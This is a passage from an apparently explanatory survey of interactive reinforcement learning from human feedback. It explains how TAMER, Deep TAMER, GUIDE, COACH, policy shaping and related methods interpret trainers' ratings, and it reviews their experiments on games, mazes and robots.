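The result also depended on who did the training. Agents trained by the best five people beat both versions of Sarsa, while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than Sarsa-20. Knox and Stone chose these groups by their agents' scores, so some of the difference must be luck, but it is still a reason not to treat human trainers as interchangeable. Technical knowledge doesn't seem to have mattered, since the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen, or slightly better.

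### Deep TAMER: learning from the screen

Linear models learn poorly from raw images because a single pixel means very little by itself. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model of the trainer with a deep neural network. Such networks usually need many examples, but a person can supply only a limited number by pressing a key.

Their main solution was to do most of the learning before the trainer arrives. The network has two parts. The first, an *encoder*, reduces the two latest game screens, each 160 by 160 pixels, from 51,200 numbers to 100. The second uses those 100 numbers to predict a rating for each available action.

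To train the encoder, Warnell and colleagues attached a decoder, a mirror-image network that learns to rebuild the original screens from the 100 numbers. Together, the encoder and decoder form an *autoencoder*. If the rebuilt screens match the originals, the 100 numbers must contain most of what was on the screen, such as where the ball is. This stage needs no human ratings, only screens from an agent that plays at random in a simulator.

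After this pre-training, the encoder stays fixed and human feedback changes only the second part. The encoder has 76,035 parameters. The second part has two layers of 16 units, or about 2,000 parameters for a game with four actions. Human feedback therefore has to set about 2,000 parameters instead of 78,000.

The second change is to credit assignment. The Mountain Car agent blended its recent time steps into a single update, while Deep TAMER treats each one as a separate example. A step's credit becomes its *importance weight* w in the loss that training tries to make small:

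loss = w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

Here h is again the trainer's signal, and a step with a weight of 0 has no effect.

Warnell and colleagues set the weights by assuming that feedback was equally likely to come at any delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds after an action. At about 20 time steps per second, that window holds 76 steps, each with a weight of about 0.013. If a trainer presses the "good" key when a bowling ball knocks down the pins, each step in the window gets equal credit, whether the agent was aiming the ball, releasing it, or doing nothing while it rolled. The agent needs many more signals to learn which of these actions earned the praise.

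The third change, the *feedback replay buffer*, helps here. The 2009 algorithm used each signal once and then discarded it. Deep TAMER stores every signal with the time steps it might refer to, and keeps relearning from random samples of the stored signals. Trainers gave about one signal every 25 time steps, so over 100 steps the network made about four updates from new signals and ten more from the buffer.

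Deep TAMER never deletes anything from its buffer, so a generous rating from the second minute of training can still influence the agent in the fourteenth. This weakens the extra influence that Knox and Stone wanted recent signals to have, a drawback that Warnell and colleagues don't discuss.

### Fifteen minutes of Atari Bowling

Warnell and colleagues tested the method on one game, Atari Bowling. The player moves a character up or down, releases the ball, and can make it curve once on its way to the pins. After days of training, several well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms had scored only between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270.

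Nine people took part. Each played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained a fresh agent for 15 minutes, giving about 1,000 signals. After 7 minutes, the agents' average score passed the trainers' average in their own games. By the end, it had also passed a professional game tester's score of about 150. Six of the nine agents finished better than their trainers, and the other three roughly matched theirs.

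Two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, Double DQN and A3C, learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes. The original linear TAMER also learned nothing useful when it was trained on the same screens in five other sessions. The people and the kind of feedback were much the same as for Deep TAMER, so live ratings weren't enough by themselves, and the agent also needed a way to interpret the screen. But Deep TAMER changed the model, the pre-training and the reuse of feedback all at once, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed.

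The 15 minutes don't include the pre-training, the trainer's 10 minutes of practice or the two games. Pre-training takes no human effort, but it requires a simulator, which someone with a physical robot may not have. Deep TAMER no longer needs the simulator once the trainer starts work, unlike the comparison-based method that Paul Christiano and colleagues published the same year, which ran about 10 million simulated steps during training.

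Bowling is also a convenient game for this approach. The screen hardly changes from one roll to the next, so an agent playing at random shows the encoder nearly everything it needs to represent. In a game with many levels, random play might never get past the first. The trainers whom the agent outperformed had played only two games. Bowling is easier to judge than to play, because steering the ball at the right moment takes some dexterity, but anybody can see whether it is heading for the pins.

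A second group, Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020), got a similar result with a different method in *FRESH*. They showed a person recordings of the agent's play and asked whether particular actions and situations were good or bad. The person could also answer "cannot tell" or skip the rest of a recording. Several networks learned to predict these answers, and where they agreed closely enough, the agent received a bonus on top of the game's own score. The agent averaged about 180 at Bowling and matched a human expert at another Atari game, Skiing. This makes it less likely that Deep TAMER's result was a fluke, but the choice of games was still favourable, since Xiao and colleagues picked Bowling and Skiing because ordinary deep learners did poorly at them.

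### Fifty trainers and continuous actions

Lingyu Zhang, Zhengran Ji and Boyuan Chen of Duke University built CREW, a software platform for experiments with human trainers, and used it to test Deep TAMER on a larger scale, with 50 trainers and three games (*CREW*, 2024). The games require continuous choices, such as a position in a maze, but Deep TAMER could originally choose only from a short list of actions. The researchers therefore added a second network that learns to propose the action with the highest predicted rating.

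The first game was a modified version of Bowling. In Find Treasure, the agent has 15 seconds to find a treasure in a maze, and it can only see the parts it has explored. Hide-and-Seek has the same images, actions and rewards, but the target is a hider who runs away. The trainers spent 5 minutes on Bowling and 10 minutes on each of the others. The algorithms used for comparison were DDPG and SAC, two reinforcement learning algorithms for continuous actions.

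Before training, all 50 trainers took tests of abilities such as reaction time and mentally rotating shapes. For the 15 with the highest scores, Deep TAMER beat the two rivals by an average of 10 points at Bowling and learned faster than them in Find Treasure, but did no better in Hide-and-Seek. The pattern was similar across all 50 trainers, although their agents performed worse on average. *CREW* concludes that Deep TAMER has difficulty with more complex tasks.

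The same laboratory then tried to fix this in *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), where trainers moved a mouse up and down over a window to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. This gives the agent a constant stream of ratings on a fine scale instead of an occasional key press. It also simplifies credit assignment, because the program can shift the stream back by a fixed delay, 2 seconds for Bowling and 1 second for the mazes.

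GUIDE isn't really a version of TAMER, because it adds each rating to the task reward and uses DDPG to maximize the total over future steps, with a discount factor of 0.99. Meanwhile, a network learns to imitate the trainer's ratings. After 10 minutes it replaces the trainer, so the agent can keep learning alone.

Again 50 people took part, none with any experience of the tasks or algorithms. All the methods performed about equally well at Bowling. In the two mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of DDPG without a human, and GUIDE reached DDPG's level in half the training time. This may be partly because trainers encouraged the agent to look around. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE's agents in Find Treasure were exploring the maze faster than DDPG's, though the difference disappeared later in training.

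GUIDE's lead over Deep TAMER was even larger, at up to 50%. If both gaps come from the same task, Deep TAMER must have done worse than DDPG there, which is hard to reconcile with its faster learning on Find Treasure in the earlier experiment. The Bowling results don't match either. Deep TAMER led by 10 points in one experiment, but the methods hardly differed in the other. Both experiments came from the same laboratory and used the same games, with 50 trainers each, so these mismatches are a reason to be careful with any single number from them.

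GUIDE also changes three things at once by using continuous ratings, adding the task reward, and taking future rewards into account. Its success shows that people's live ratings carry useful information about harder tasks, but TAMER's method may not extract it.

### What happens after the trainer leaves

Trainers had only 10 minutes with each of GUIDE's maze agents, so the results depend heavily on how well the network imitates the trainers afterwards. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) suspected that the network was learning from inconsistent ratings. A trainer might reward an agent for exploring early on, then penalize the same behaviour later because the agent should be heading for the treasure by then. A network trained on both ratings for similar behaviour will predict something in between.

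They reused the recorded ratings from GUIDE and turned them into comparisons. Their program takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover about 5 seconds, and compares every possible pair, 45 in all. The behaviour with the higher rating counts as better, unless the two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, in which case the pair counts as a tie. The trainer's standards presumably don't change much in 5 seconds, so it no longer matters if the trainer was stricter ten minutes earlier. A reward model then learns from the pairs and trains the agent for another 15 minutes at Bowling or 50 minutes in the mazes.

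This method beat GUIDE on all three games when it used feedback from the 15 trainers who did best on the ability tests. With feedback from all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure, which Ji and Chen blame on noisy feedback from the weaker trainers. Their second method has the reward models of all 50 trainers vote on each pair, and it gave the best results throughout.

In both mazes, the voting method beat a reward that experts had written by hand. The agent earns that reward by exploring until the target is visible and then getting closer to it. Zhang and colleagues had treated the hand-written reward as an upper limit on what human feedback could achieve. But the voting method used more than 8 hours of feedback per maze, from 50 people at 10 minutes each, compared with 10 minutes for each of GUIDE's agents.

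The baselines in all of these experiments are fairly old. DDPG dates from 2015 and SAC from 2018. The Duke group had a reason to choose DDPG, which by 2021 had become the preferred basis for learning continuous control from images. But none of the experiments includes, for example, a baseline that has already learned from other games or one that builds a model of its environment and plans with it. Such baselines might also need fewer trials, so it is hard to say how much of the advantage would remain against them.

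### Robots

Learning from fewer samples would be most useful on real robots, where trials are expensive, but the experiments there are also the smallest. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) found 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which real people gave feedback to a learning robot and the researchers measured effects on both the person and the robot. It lists ten with fewer than 25 participants and only five larger ones.

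In several of these studies, the robot had already learned a working policy, often in simulation, before any person gave feedback. Coroiu and colleagues describe this as part of the usual development process, in which human feedback then adapts the robot to its users. Knox and Stone's trainers, by contrast, started with an agent that knew nothing about what was good. A speed advantage in the first few trials matters less if the robot has already done those trials in a simulator.

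It is also unclear how often to give feedback. In *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022) varied the frequency for simulated robot arms learning which joint positions would bring the hand to a given point. They found no single best frequency, and their results suggest that the frequency should change as the arm gets better at the task.

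Some recent work tries to replace deliberate ratings with brain signals. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) describes a robot arm that learns from the electrical response in an observer's brain when the arm seems to make a mistake. A decoder estimates the probability that the person noticed an error, and the program adds this to a sparse task reward. The arm's average success rate was 0.22 without the brain signal and between 0.14 and 0.37 with it, depending on how much weight the signal had. The spread around each of these averages was between 0.32 and 0.45, so the best setting may not be a real improvement. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) measures blood flow in the brain and learns from a limited set of recordings instead of live training. The person doesn't have to speak or move, but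 the agent can't try something new and see how the person reacts.

### Which tasks give TAMER an advantage

The advantage is greatest when the task's own reward comes late but a spectator can see early on whether things are going well, as in Tetris and Atari Bowling. This is much less true of the Duke version of Bowling, where one action sets the ball's position and steering, and the pins fall soon afterwards. A reinforcement learner therefore gets nearly immediate feedback without human help. That may be why Zhang and colleagues found so little difference between the methods on this game, although the 10-point lead in *CREW* is evidence against this explanation.

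A programmer can sometimes supply early feedback instead. The hand-written maze reward did better than any single trainer's ratings on average, presumably because it gives feedback without delay or lapses in attention. It works only because the program contains the treasure's location and a way to measure distance to it. Nobody has an equally simple formula for making a robot move politely through a crowd, so a person's judgement is more useful for tasks like that.

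TAMER also learns faster when it has less to learn from the ratings. In Tetris, it used them to set the weights on about twenty features, and in Mountain Car it worked from the car's position and speed. Deep TAMER started with an encoder already trained to summarize the screen. Linear TAMER had neither good features nor pre-training on Bowling, and 15 minutes of feedback achieved nothing. TAMER is therefore better suited to tasks where someone can prepare a compact description of the task's state, by hand or from unrated recordings.

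Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek differ mainly in whether the target moves, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of that movement. Deep TAMER learned faster than competing methods in Find Treasure, where the target stays still, but lost this advantage in Hide-and-Seek, where the target runs away. In Hide-and-Seek, trainers with quicker reactions also produced better agents. A rating that arrives a second late still applies to walking towards a treasure, but a hider may have turned a corner by then, and the same move may no longer make sense.

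TAMER's advantage matters most when training has to be short. Sarsa-20 caught up with it after five episodes of Mountain Car, and in Tetris the search programs kept improving for thousands of games after TAMER's trainers could no longer give useful feedback.

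## What a trainer's signal means: reward, value or advantage

When a trainer presses the "good" key, the agent receives +1, and the algorithm's designer has to decide what that number measures. It could be a reward, which the agent should add to later rewards. In TAMER, it is a sample of how good the action is in the long run. In COACH, a method from 2017, it is how much better the action was than what the agent usually does. Other methods ignore its size and treat it as evidence about which action is right. The choice matters because the same key presses can teach an agent to reach a goal under one interpretation and avoid it under another.

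### Ratings as rewards to add up

Cobot and the kitchen robot treated human signals as ordinary rewards. On this reading, the agent tries to maximise its return, with the trainer's signal h in place of the task reward. A Q-learning agent does this with the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (h + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′.

Treating the trainer's signal as reward goes wrong when trainers praise progress. Suppose an agent is three steps from a goal, the episode ends when it arrives, and the trainer gives +1 for nearly every step because the agent is roughly doing what it should. With γ = 0.9, the direct route has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Walking in a circle at +1 per step has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so an agent that maximises its return will circle forever. To make the direct route worth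 more, the trainer would have to give more than 10 for the last step. With γ = 0.99 it would take more than 100, and with γ = 1 no finite reward would be enough.

Punishing wrong steps helps only if the punishment is strong enough. If the agent alternates between a step towards the goal for +1 and a step back for −0.5, it earns 2.89, which is more than the 2.71 it earns by going straight to the goal. If the trainer gives −1 for the step back, the agent earns only 0.53 from the loop, so it heads for the goal.

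Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), called this the *positive circuits* problem. Researchers already knew that careless hand-written bonuses could produce such loops. Knox and Stone added that human trainers are likely to produce them too, because people praise more than they punish. In the kitchen robot experiment, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative signals during the first quarter of training, when the robot was usually at its worst. Knox and Stone also checked 46 of their own TAMER trainers, 27 for Tetris and 19 for Mountain Car. Of these, 45 gave more praise than punishment, and one gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more praise.

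A myopic agent doesn't have this problem. With γ = 0 it compares only the next ratings, so the trainer only has to rate the step towards the goal higher than the alternatives. Earlier researchers had already discounted future reward more steeply than usual, apparently without anyone noticing the pattern. In ordinary reinforcement learning γ is rarely below 0.9, but Cobot used 0.7 and the kitchen robot 0.75. One project on controlling a prosthetic arm used 0.99, but with time steps of 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for only about 13% of its value.

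### Discount factors with real trainers

Knox and Stone first tested the problem using models of 19 Mountain Car trainers from their earlier experiment. They froze each model and had a reinforcement learning agent practise for 4,000 episodes, using the model's predicted ratings as its reward. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible score, in which the car didn't reach the top of the hill within the limit of 400 steps. With γ = 0.99, 18 models led to that score. For every model, the agent received more predicted approval per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so the agents were succeeding at maximising their reward. Knox and Stone watched five of the γ = 1 agents, and each was repeating a loop.

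Those 19 people had trained myopic agents, and they might have given different signals to a far-sighted one. So Knox and Stone recruited new trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each an agent with one of five discount factors. The agent was a simulated robot in a maze of 30 cells, and the shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. Training stopped after the robot reached the goal five times or took 300 steps.

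Success fell steadily as the discount factor γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006). The evidence for a difference between 0 and 0.9 was weaker (p = 0.03), and the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. With only 7 to 10 people for each value, the experiment is better evidence for the general trend than for any particular cut-off.

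The trainers adapted to their agents. All ten who trained a myopic agent gave more praise than punishment, while most of those whose agents had a γ of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." But 35 of the 42 models learned in the experiment still contained at least one loop with a positive total reward, including half of the models from trainers who had mostly punished.

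Not every trainer is biased towards praise. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (Li, Gomez and colleagues, 2019) used a similar maze, and the only trainer was a member of the research team. Only 18 to 25% of the trainer's signals to the ordinary TAMER agent were positive, depending on the discount factor. In every trial, even with γ = 0.99, the trainer continued until the agent had learned an optimal policy. An expert who knows how the algorithm works can therefore avoid the loops, but that is little help to the untrained users Knox and Stone designed TAMER for.

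### VI-TAMER: a far-sighted agent that reaches the goal

Ignoring future ratings also has a drawback. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) write in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* that the trainer of a myopic agent has to "micromanage" its behaviour.

Knox and Stone got a far-sighted agent to work by changing what happens when it reaches the goal. In an *episodic* task, the rewards stop when the agent reaches the goal. In a *continuing* task, the agent goes back to the start, and the rewards it gets from then on still count towards the actions that led to the goal. In the example with +1 for every step, reaching the goal and starting again now earns 10, the same as circling, so any extra praise for reaching the goal makes reaching it the better choice. In a continuing task with γ below 1, adding the same amount to every rating leaves the best policy unchanged, so a trainer's tendency to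 rate generously no longer matters.

The algorithm, VI-TAMER, comes from Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013). One part learns Ĥ from the trainer's signals in the usual way. The other part uses value iteration, a standard planning method, to recalculate the value of every cell in the maze:

V(s) ← max [Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the cell that action a leads to, and the maximum is over the available actions. The agent then takes the action that maximizes the expression in brackets. The program goes through all 30 cells about 40 times per step, so a new signal affects the agent's plans almost immediately. Ĥ now means a reward that the agent adds up. With γ = 0 the second term disappears, and the agent chooses actions as TAMER does.

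In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment as a continuing task with 107 trainers. Success no longer depended on the discount factor γ, as long as γ was below 1. Full success was most common at γ = 0.99, which had done badly in the episodic version.

They then tested what the successful agents had learned beyond the route itself. At γ = 0.99 there were 19 such agents. When they started from ten cells off the best route, 18 of them reached the goal from every one. Next, Knox and Stone put an obstacle two cells before the goal, which blocked the best route but left a detour open:

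| Discount factor | Successful agents that found the detour |
|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | none |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 1 of 12 |

Far-sighted agents therefore cope better when the environment changes, although more than half failed even at γ = 0.99. The result from the off-route cells is harder to interpret, because agents with different discount factors may have spent different amounts of time in those cells during training. Both tests also gave the agent a correct map of the maze. A myopic agent couldn't make much use of the map, because it had only the trainer's ratings of individual moves, and nobody had taught it the detour.

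VI-TAMER isn't practical for a task like Tetris, where no program could go through all 2²⁰⁰ states. Knox and Stone therefore tried a version that plans up to 40 steps ahead from the agent's current state. Even in the continuing maze with γ = 0.99, this agent typically took 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. They suspect the trainers' generosity is again the cause. Every cell starts with a value of 0, and praise raises the values of the cells the agent has visited, so the agent stays among them. Because it doesn't go near the goal, the trainer can't praise the moves there. To address this, Li and colleagues showed the agent one route to the goal before training, which reduced the feedback it needed.

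### Ratings that depend on what the agent did before

TAMER treats a trainer's signal as close to the optimal value Q*(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. If this is right, a trainer's rating of an action shouldn't depend on how well the agent has been doing lately. James MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

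They asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After every step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels that ranged from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The dog couldn't actually learn. In its first two walks it behaved badly (straight through the green), acceptably (around the green, but by a longer route) or well (by the shortest permitted route), depending on the group. In the third walk every dog took the acceptable route. The experiment therefore compares ratings of an identical first step by people who had seen different behaviour before it:

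| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating | Sign of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | positive |
| Acceptable | −18.3 | −23.5 | zero |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | negative |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and punish it when it wasn't. This *policy-dependent feedback* is a serious problem for any method that relies on each action having one fixed rating in each state.

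MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that a trainer's signal resembles the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), under the agent's current policy. The experiment supports this only in part. The acceptable dog got the lowest average rating, though the difference between it and the good dog wasn't significant. If people rated by advantage, the good dog should have got the lowest ratings and the acceptable dog about 0, since it was repeating what it had done before. Perhaps people were losing patience with a dog that had taken the same detour three times. The researchers had also told each group beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", so some of the effect may come from the label.

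Their other argument for the advantage is that it matches useful ways of training. Suppose three actions in some state have values of 2, 5 and 9. If the agent nearly always takes the worst action, V is about 2 and the middle action has an advantage of +3, so it deserves praise. Once the agent nearly always takes the best action, V is about 9 and the middle action has an advantage of −4. Animal trainers similarly reward a rough attempt at first and later stop accepting it. The best action's advantage shrinks to 0 as the agent adopts it, so the trainer can gradually stop praising it. Because the advantage has a size, a trainer can also respond more strongly to the changes that matter most.

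### How COACH uses the signal

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is based on actor-critic learning, in which one part of the program, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates whether each action went better or worse than expected. MacGlashan and colleagues removed the critic and used the trainer's feedback f in its place. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, and the update is

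θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

The gradient ∇π(a|s) is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. Dividing by π(a|s) compensates for the agent taking, and therefore updating, its more probable actions more often.

Suppose a robot chooses between "stay", with probability 0.6, and "forward", with probability 0.4, and each action has its own preference score. The robot stays, and the trainer gives +1. With a step size of 0.5, the probability of staying rises to about 0.69. With −1, it would fall to about 0.50. The update does not compare the rating with a target number, so positive feedback, however weak, always makes the action more likely.

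Advantage feedback also avoids the loops. Under any policy, the advantages of the actions the agent takes average 0 in each state, because each action is measured against the policy's average there. An agent that habitually walks in circles therefore receives zero feedback on average for continuing. This holds only if the trainer's feedback reflects advantage, which a constant +1 for every step would not.

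*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, by Ishaan Shah and colleagues, describes a case where COACH fails. Suppose going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately and then nothing. The trainer gives these immediate rewards as feedback. With a discount factor of 0.5, left is worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so the agent should go right. COACH passes feedback back to earlier actions without applying the task's discount factor, so it values left at 14 and chooses it. Shah and colleagues fixed this by multiplying each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. They proved that their version, E-COACH, converges whether the feedback is reward, advantage, or simply 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one. The proofs assume that the trainer follows one of these schemes consistently, and the policy E-COACH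 converges to may be only a local optimum.

### Five behaviours on a robot, and how TAMER forgot them

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose one of five actions: forward, backward, turn either way, or do nothing. One of the researchers trained it by sending +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. It learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, each in less than two minutes. Three were simple, such as following the ball. For the fourth, the trainer taught the robot separately how to behave around the ball and around the cylinder, so that it would travel back and forth when both were present. For the fifth, the trainer used a lure, as animal trainers do. After teaching the robot to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, then gave +4 to reinforce the whole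 sequence.

With TAMER, the robot learned the three simple behaviours but neither of the others. It tended to forget old lessons while learning new ones, so the trainer had to repeat the old ones. MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case in which this happened every time. They pressed the reward button many times in quick succession to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it moved forward.

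This happens because TAMER treats each signal as a target for Ĥ. Suppose the many rapid presses had raised Ĥ for staying to 2.5, and Ĥ for moving forward was 2.0. The trainer then presses once to encourage the robot to keep staying. That press has a value of 1, so the error is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. With a step size of 0.5, Ĥ for staying drops to 1.75, which is lower than 2.0, so the robot moves.

This is a real flaw, but the robot test is weak evidence of how often it matters. The only trainer had helped develop COACH and gradually reduced praise in the way COACH is designed for. The failure with the lure also has another explanation. TAMER could credit a signal only to what the robot had done between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier. When the trainer gave a +4 in COACH, an action from two minutes earlier still got about 70% of the weight given to a recent one. This difference in credit assignment would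 have affected the result whatever the trainer's signals meant.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) presents a later version of COACH for neural networks, in which feedback can only be −1, 0 or 1. The feedback still indicates whether the agent should take an action more or less often, but the trainer can no longer use a single signal to mark one improvement as larger than another, as the advantage reading allows.

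### Does giving recent ratings more weight solve the problem?

TAMER gives recent ratings more influence because Knox and Stone expected trainers' standards to rise. This weighting is reasonable if a trainer becomes stricter about everything and keeps rating.

TAMER works less well when praise fades. In the earlier example of three actions worth 2, 5 and 9, suppose the trainer praises the middle action with +3 while the agent is still bad at the task, and later praises the best one with +4. As the trainer gets used to the agent taking the best action, the ratings for it drop to +2 and then +1. Ĥ for the best action falls too, while Ĥ for the middle action stays at about +3 because the agent no longer takes it and so gets no new ratings for it. TAMER eventually switches back to the middle action. Giving more weight to recent data makes this happen sooner, because the recent ratings are the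 misleading ones.

The trainer would presumably punish the lapse, and the agent would then return to the best action. The extra weight on recent ratings would make this happen sooner too. So when an attentive trainer's agent unlearns an action, the trainer mostly just has to give more feedback. The greater danger is that the trainer leaves while the praise is fading, so nobody corrects the agent when it slips. TAMER partly protects against this by skipping steps where the trainer is silent. Only weak praise causes unlearning, so a trainer can safely go straight from full praise to none.

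Shah and colleagues compared the algorithms in a simulated 10-by-10 grid, with a program giving the feedback. TAMER did poorly with advantage feedback, while E-COACH and Q-learning did well, though they note that TAMER has done well with the same kind of feedback in other experiments. TAMER's successes with ordinary people as trainers in Tetris, Mountain Car and Atari Bowling also suggest that it can work when a trainer's standards shift a fair amount, at least in short sessions. Ji and Chen's Pref-GUIDE, from 2025, avoids the problem of shifting standards by comparing only ratings given a few seconds apart. Its gains with the best trainers are what one would expect if standards shift over a session.

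### Ratings as evidence about the right action

The size of a rating causes much of this trouble, and some methods do without it. Shane Griffith and colleagues published an approach called *policy shaping* in 2013. As Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, the method treats feedback as a label that says whether an action was optimal and uses it directly as advice about the policy. (MacGlashan and colleagues confusingly use the same term for the trainer's habit of praising an improvement and later punishing it.)

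The simplest model of this kind needs only Bayes' rule. Suppose a trainer labels an action correctly with probability C, and the agent starts out thinking that the action is equally likely to be right or wrong. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is

P(right) = Cᐞ / (Cᐞ + (1 − C)ᐞ), with the exponent ᐞ standing for Δ

Each "right" label adds 1 to Δ and each "wrong" label subtracts 1. With C = 0.8, three "right" labels and one "wrong" label give Δ = 2 and a probability of 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Another "right" label raises the probability to about 0.98, so weak praise can't make the agent abandon a good action here, although it did with the TurtleBot.

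The model fails if the trainer praises an action only because it is an improvement. Suppose the virtual dog takes the long way round and the trainer gives it ten "right" labels because it has stopped walking on the green squares. If the trainer later wants the shortest route, they must give ten "wrong" labels just to bring the probability back to one half. MacGlashan and colleagues object to both policy shaping and TAMER because both assume that feedback doesn't depend on the agent's current behaviour.

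### What silence means

Robert Loftin and colleagues (2014, 2016) also treated feedback as evidence about the right action, and they included steps where the trainer gives no feedback. Their method, SABL, models how often a particular trainer gives explicit praise or punishment, and can learn these frequencies during training.

Suppose one trainer praises 80% of right actions, punishes only 20% of wrong ones, and otherwise stays silent. Silence then follows 20% of right actions and 80% of wrong ones, so when this trainer is silent, the agent multiplies its odds that the action was right by 20/80, or 1/4. For a trainer who mostly punishes, with the percentages reversed, silence is equally strong evidence that the action was right, and the agent multiplies those odds by 4. Li and colleagues report that Loftin's algorithms learned faster than ones that treated feedback as a numerical reward.

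Interpreting silence this way is more informative than ignoring it, as TAMER does, but it depends on the trainer still paying attention. If a trainer who mostly praises stops watching, the agent will take every silent step as a sign that it is doing something wrong. The agent can make a similar mistake if the trainer gradually stops praising actions it has mastered, because silence that used to mean "wrong" now means "fine". COACH handles fading praise better because it treats silence as f = 0 and leaves the policy unchanged, which fits an action that is no better or worse than usual.

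MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers may give less feedback over time because they rate by advantage, or just because they get tired. Li and colleagues looked for another source of information to use when trainers stop giving feedback. They filmed the faces of 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam who were training an agent to play a version of *Super Mario*. The agent learned only from the feedback visitors gave by pressing keys. Afterwards, the researchers trained a network to predict the key presses from the recorded faces. In a simulation, an agent could learn from these predictions alone. Telling visitors that their expressions would count made their faces easier to read, probably because they exaggerated their expressions.

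### Reward and punishment as communication

Mark Ho, one of the researchers behind COACH, argued with other colleagues in the 2019 article *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* that these readings should start from what people are trying to do. A learner should try to get more of a signal if it is a reinforcement, but should work out what the trainer wants if it is communication. If it is communication, a +1 for a step towards the goal doesn't mean that the trainer wants the step repeated. Shah and colleagues cite this work as behavioural evidence that trainers don't typically report a task's immediate rewards. MacGlashan and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Ho's group, among other studies, for the finding that treating human feedback as reward often creates loops.

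The idea explains the failure of far-sighted agents quite well, but it doesn't show which of the other readings is right. A trainer who says "good" might mean that the action is correct, as in policy shaping, or that it is better than last time, as in COACH. The dog experiment suggests that people often mean "better than last time", at least when they know how the learner behaved before.

Telling people to judge only whether an action is correct, then treating their answers as reward, can also fail. Shah and colleagues show that a Q-learning agent given 1 for every correct action and 0 for every wrong one should learn exactly the policy the trainer has in mind, but they add up the feedback over an endless series of steps. If the episode ends at the goal, as in the three-step example, an agent with γ = 0.9 earns 2.71 by going there directly. It earns 1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + … = 5.26 by alternating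 forever between a correct step forward and a wrong step back. The agent therefore does better by never reaching the goal, even though the trainer has labelled every step accurately.

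## Combining human feedback with a task's own reward

TAMER ignores the task reward even when there is one. That suits a trainer who wants to decide what counts as good behaviour, but it wastes information when everybody agrees on the goal and a program can score performance. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes human signals as rich but flawed, and the task reward as poor but flawless. The task reward often comes late, but it can't be wrong about the goal because it defines the goal. A trainer can respond at once, but may be mistaken, bored or too easily satisfied.

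This fits TAMER's results when it is used alone, where it improves quickly at first but levels off at a low level of performance. An agent that used both signals might improve as quickly as TAMER at first and eventually perform as well as a reinforcement learner. The obvious way to combine them is to add the predicted rating to the task reward, which is shaping in the reinforcement learning sense, but this can change which policy is best.

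### Bonuses that change the best policy, and bonuses that don't

Suppose a task has two states, A and B. From A, the agent can only step forward to B. From B, it can finish, which ends the episode with a task reward of 1, or step back to A. All other task rewards are 0, and γ is 0.9. A trainer has praised stepping forward and finishing, so Ĥ is 1 for both. The trainer never saw the agent step back, so Ĥ is 0 for stepping back.

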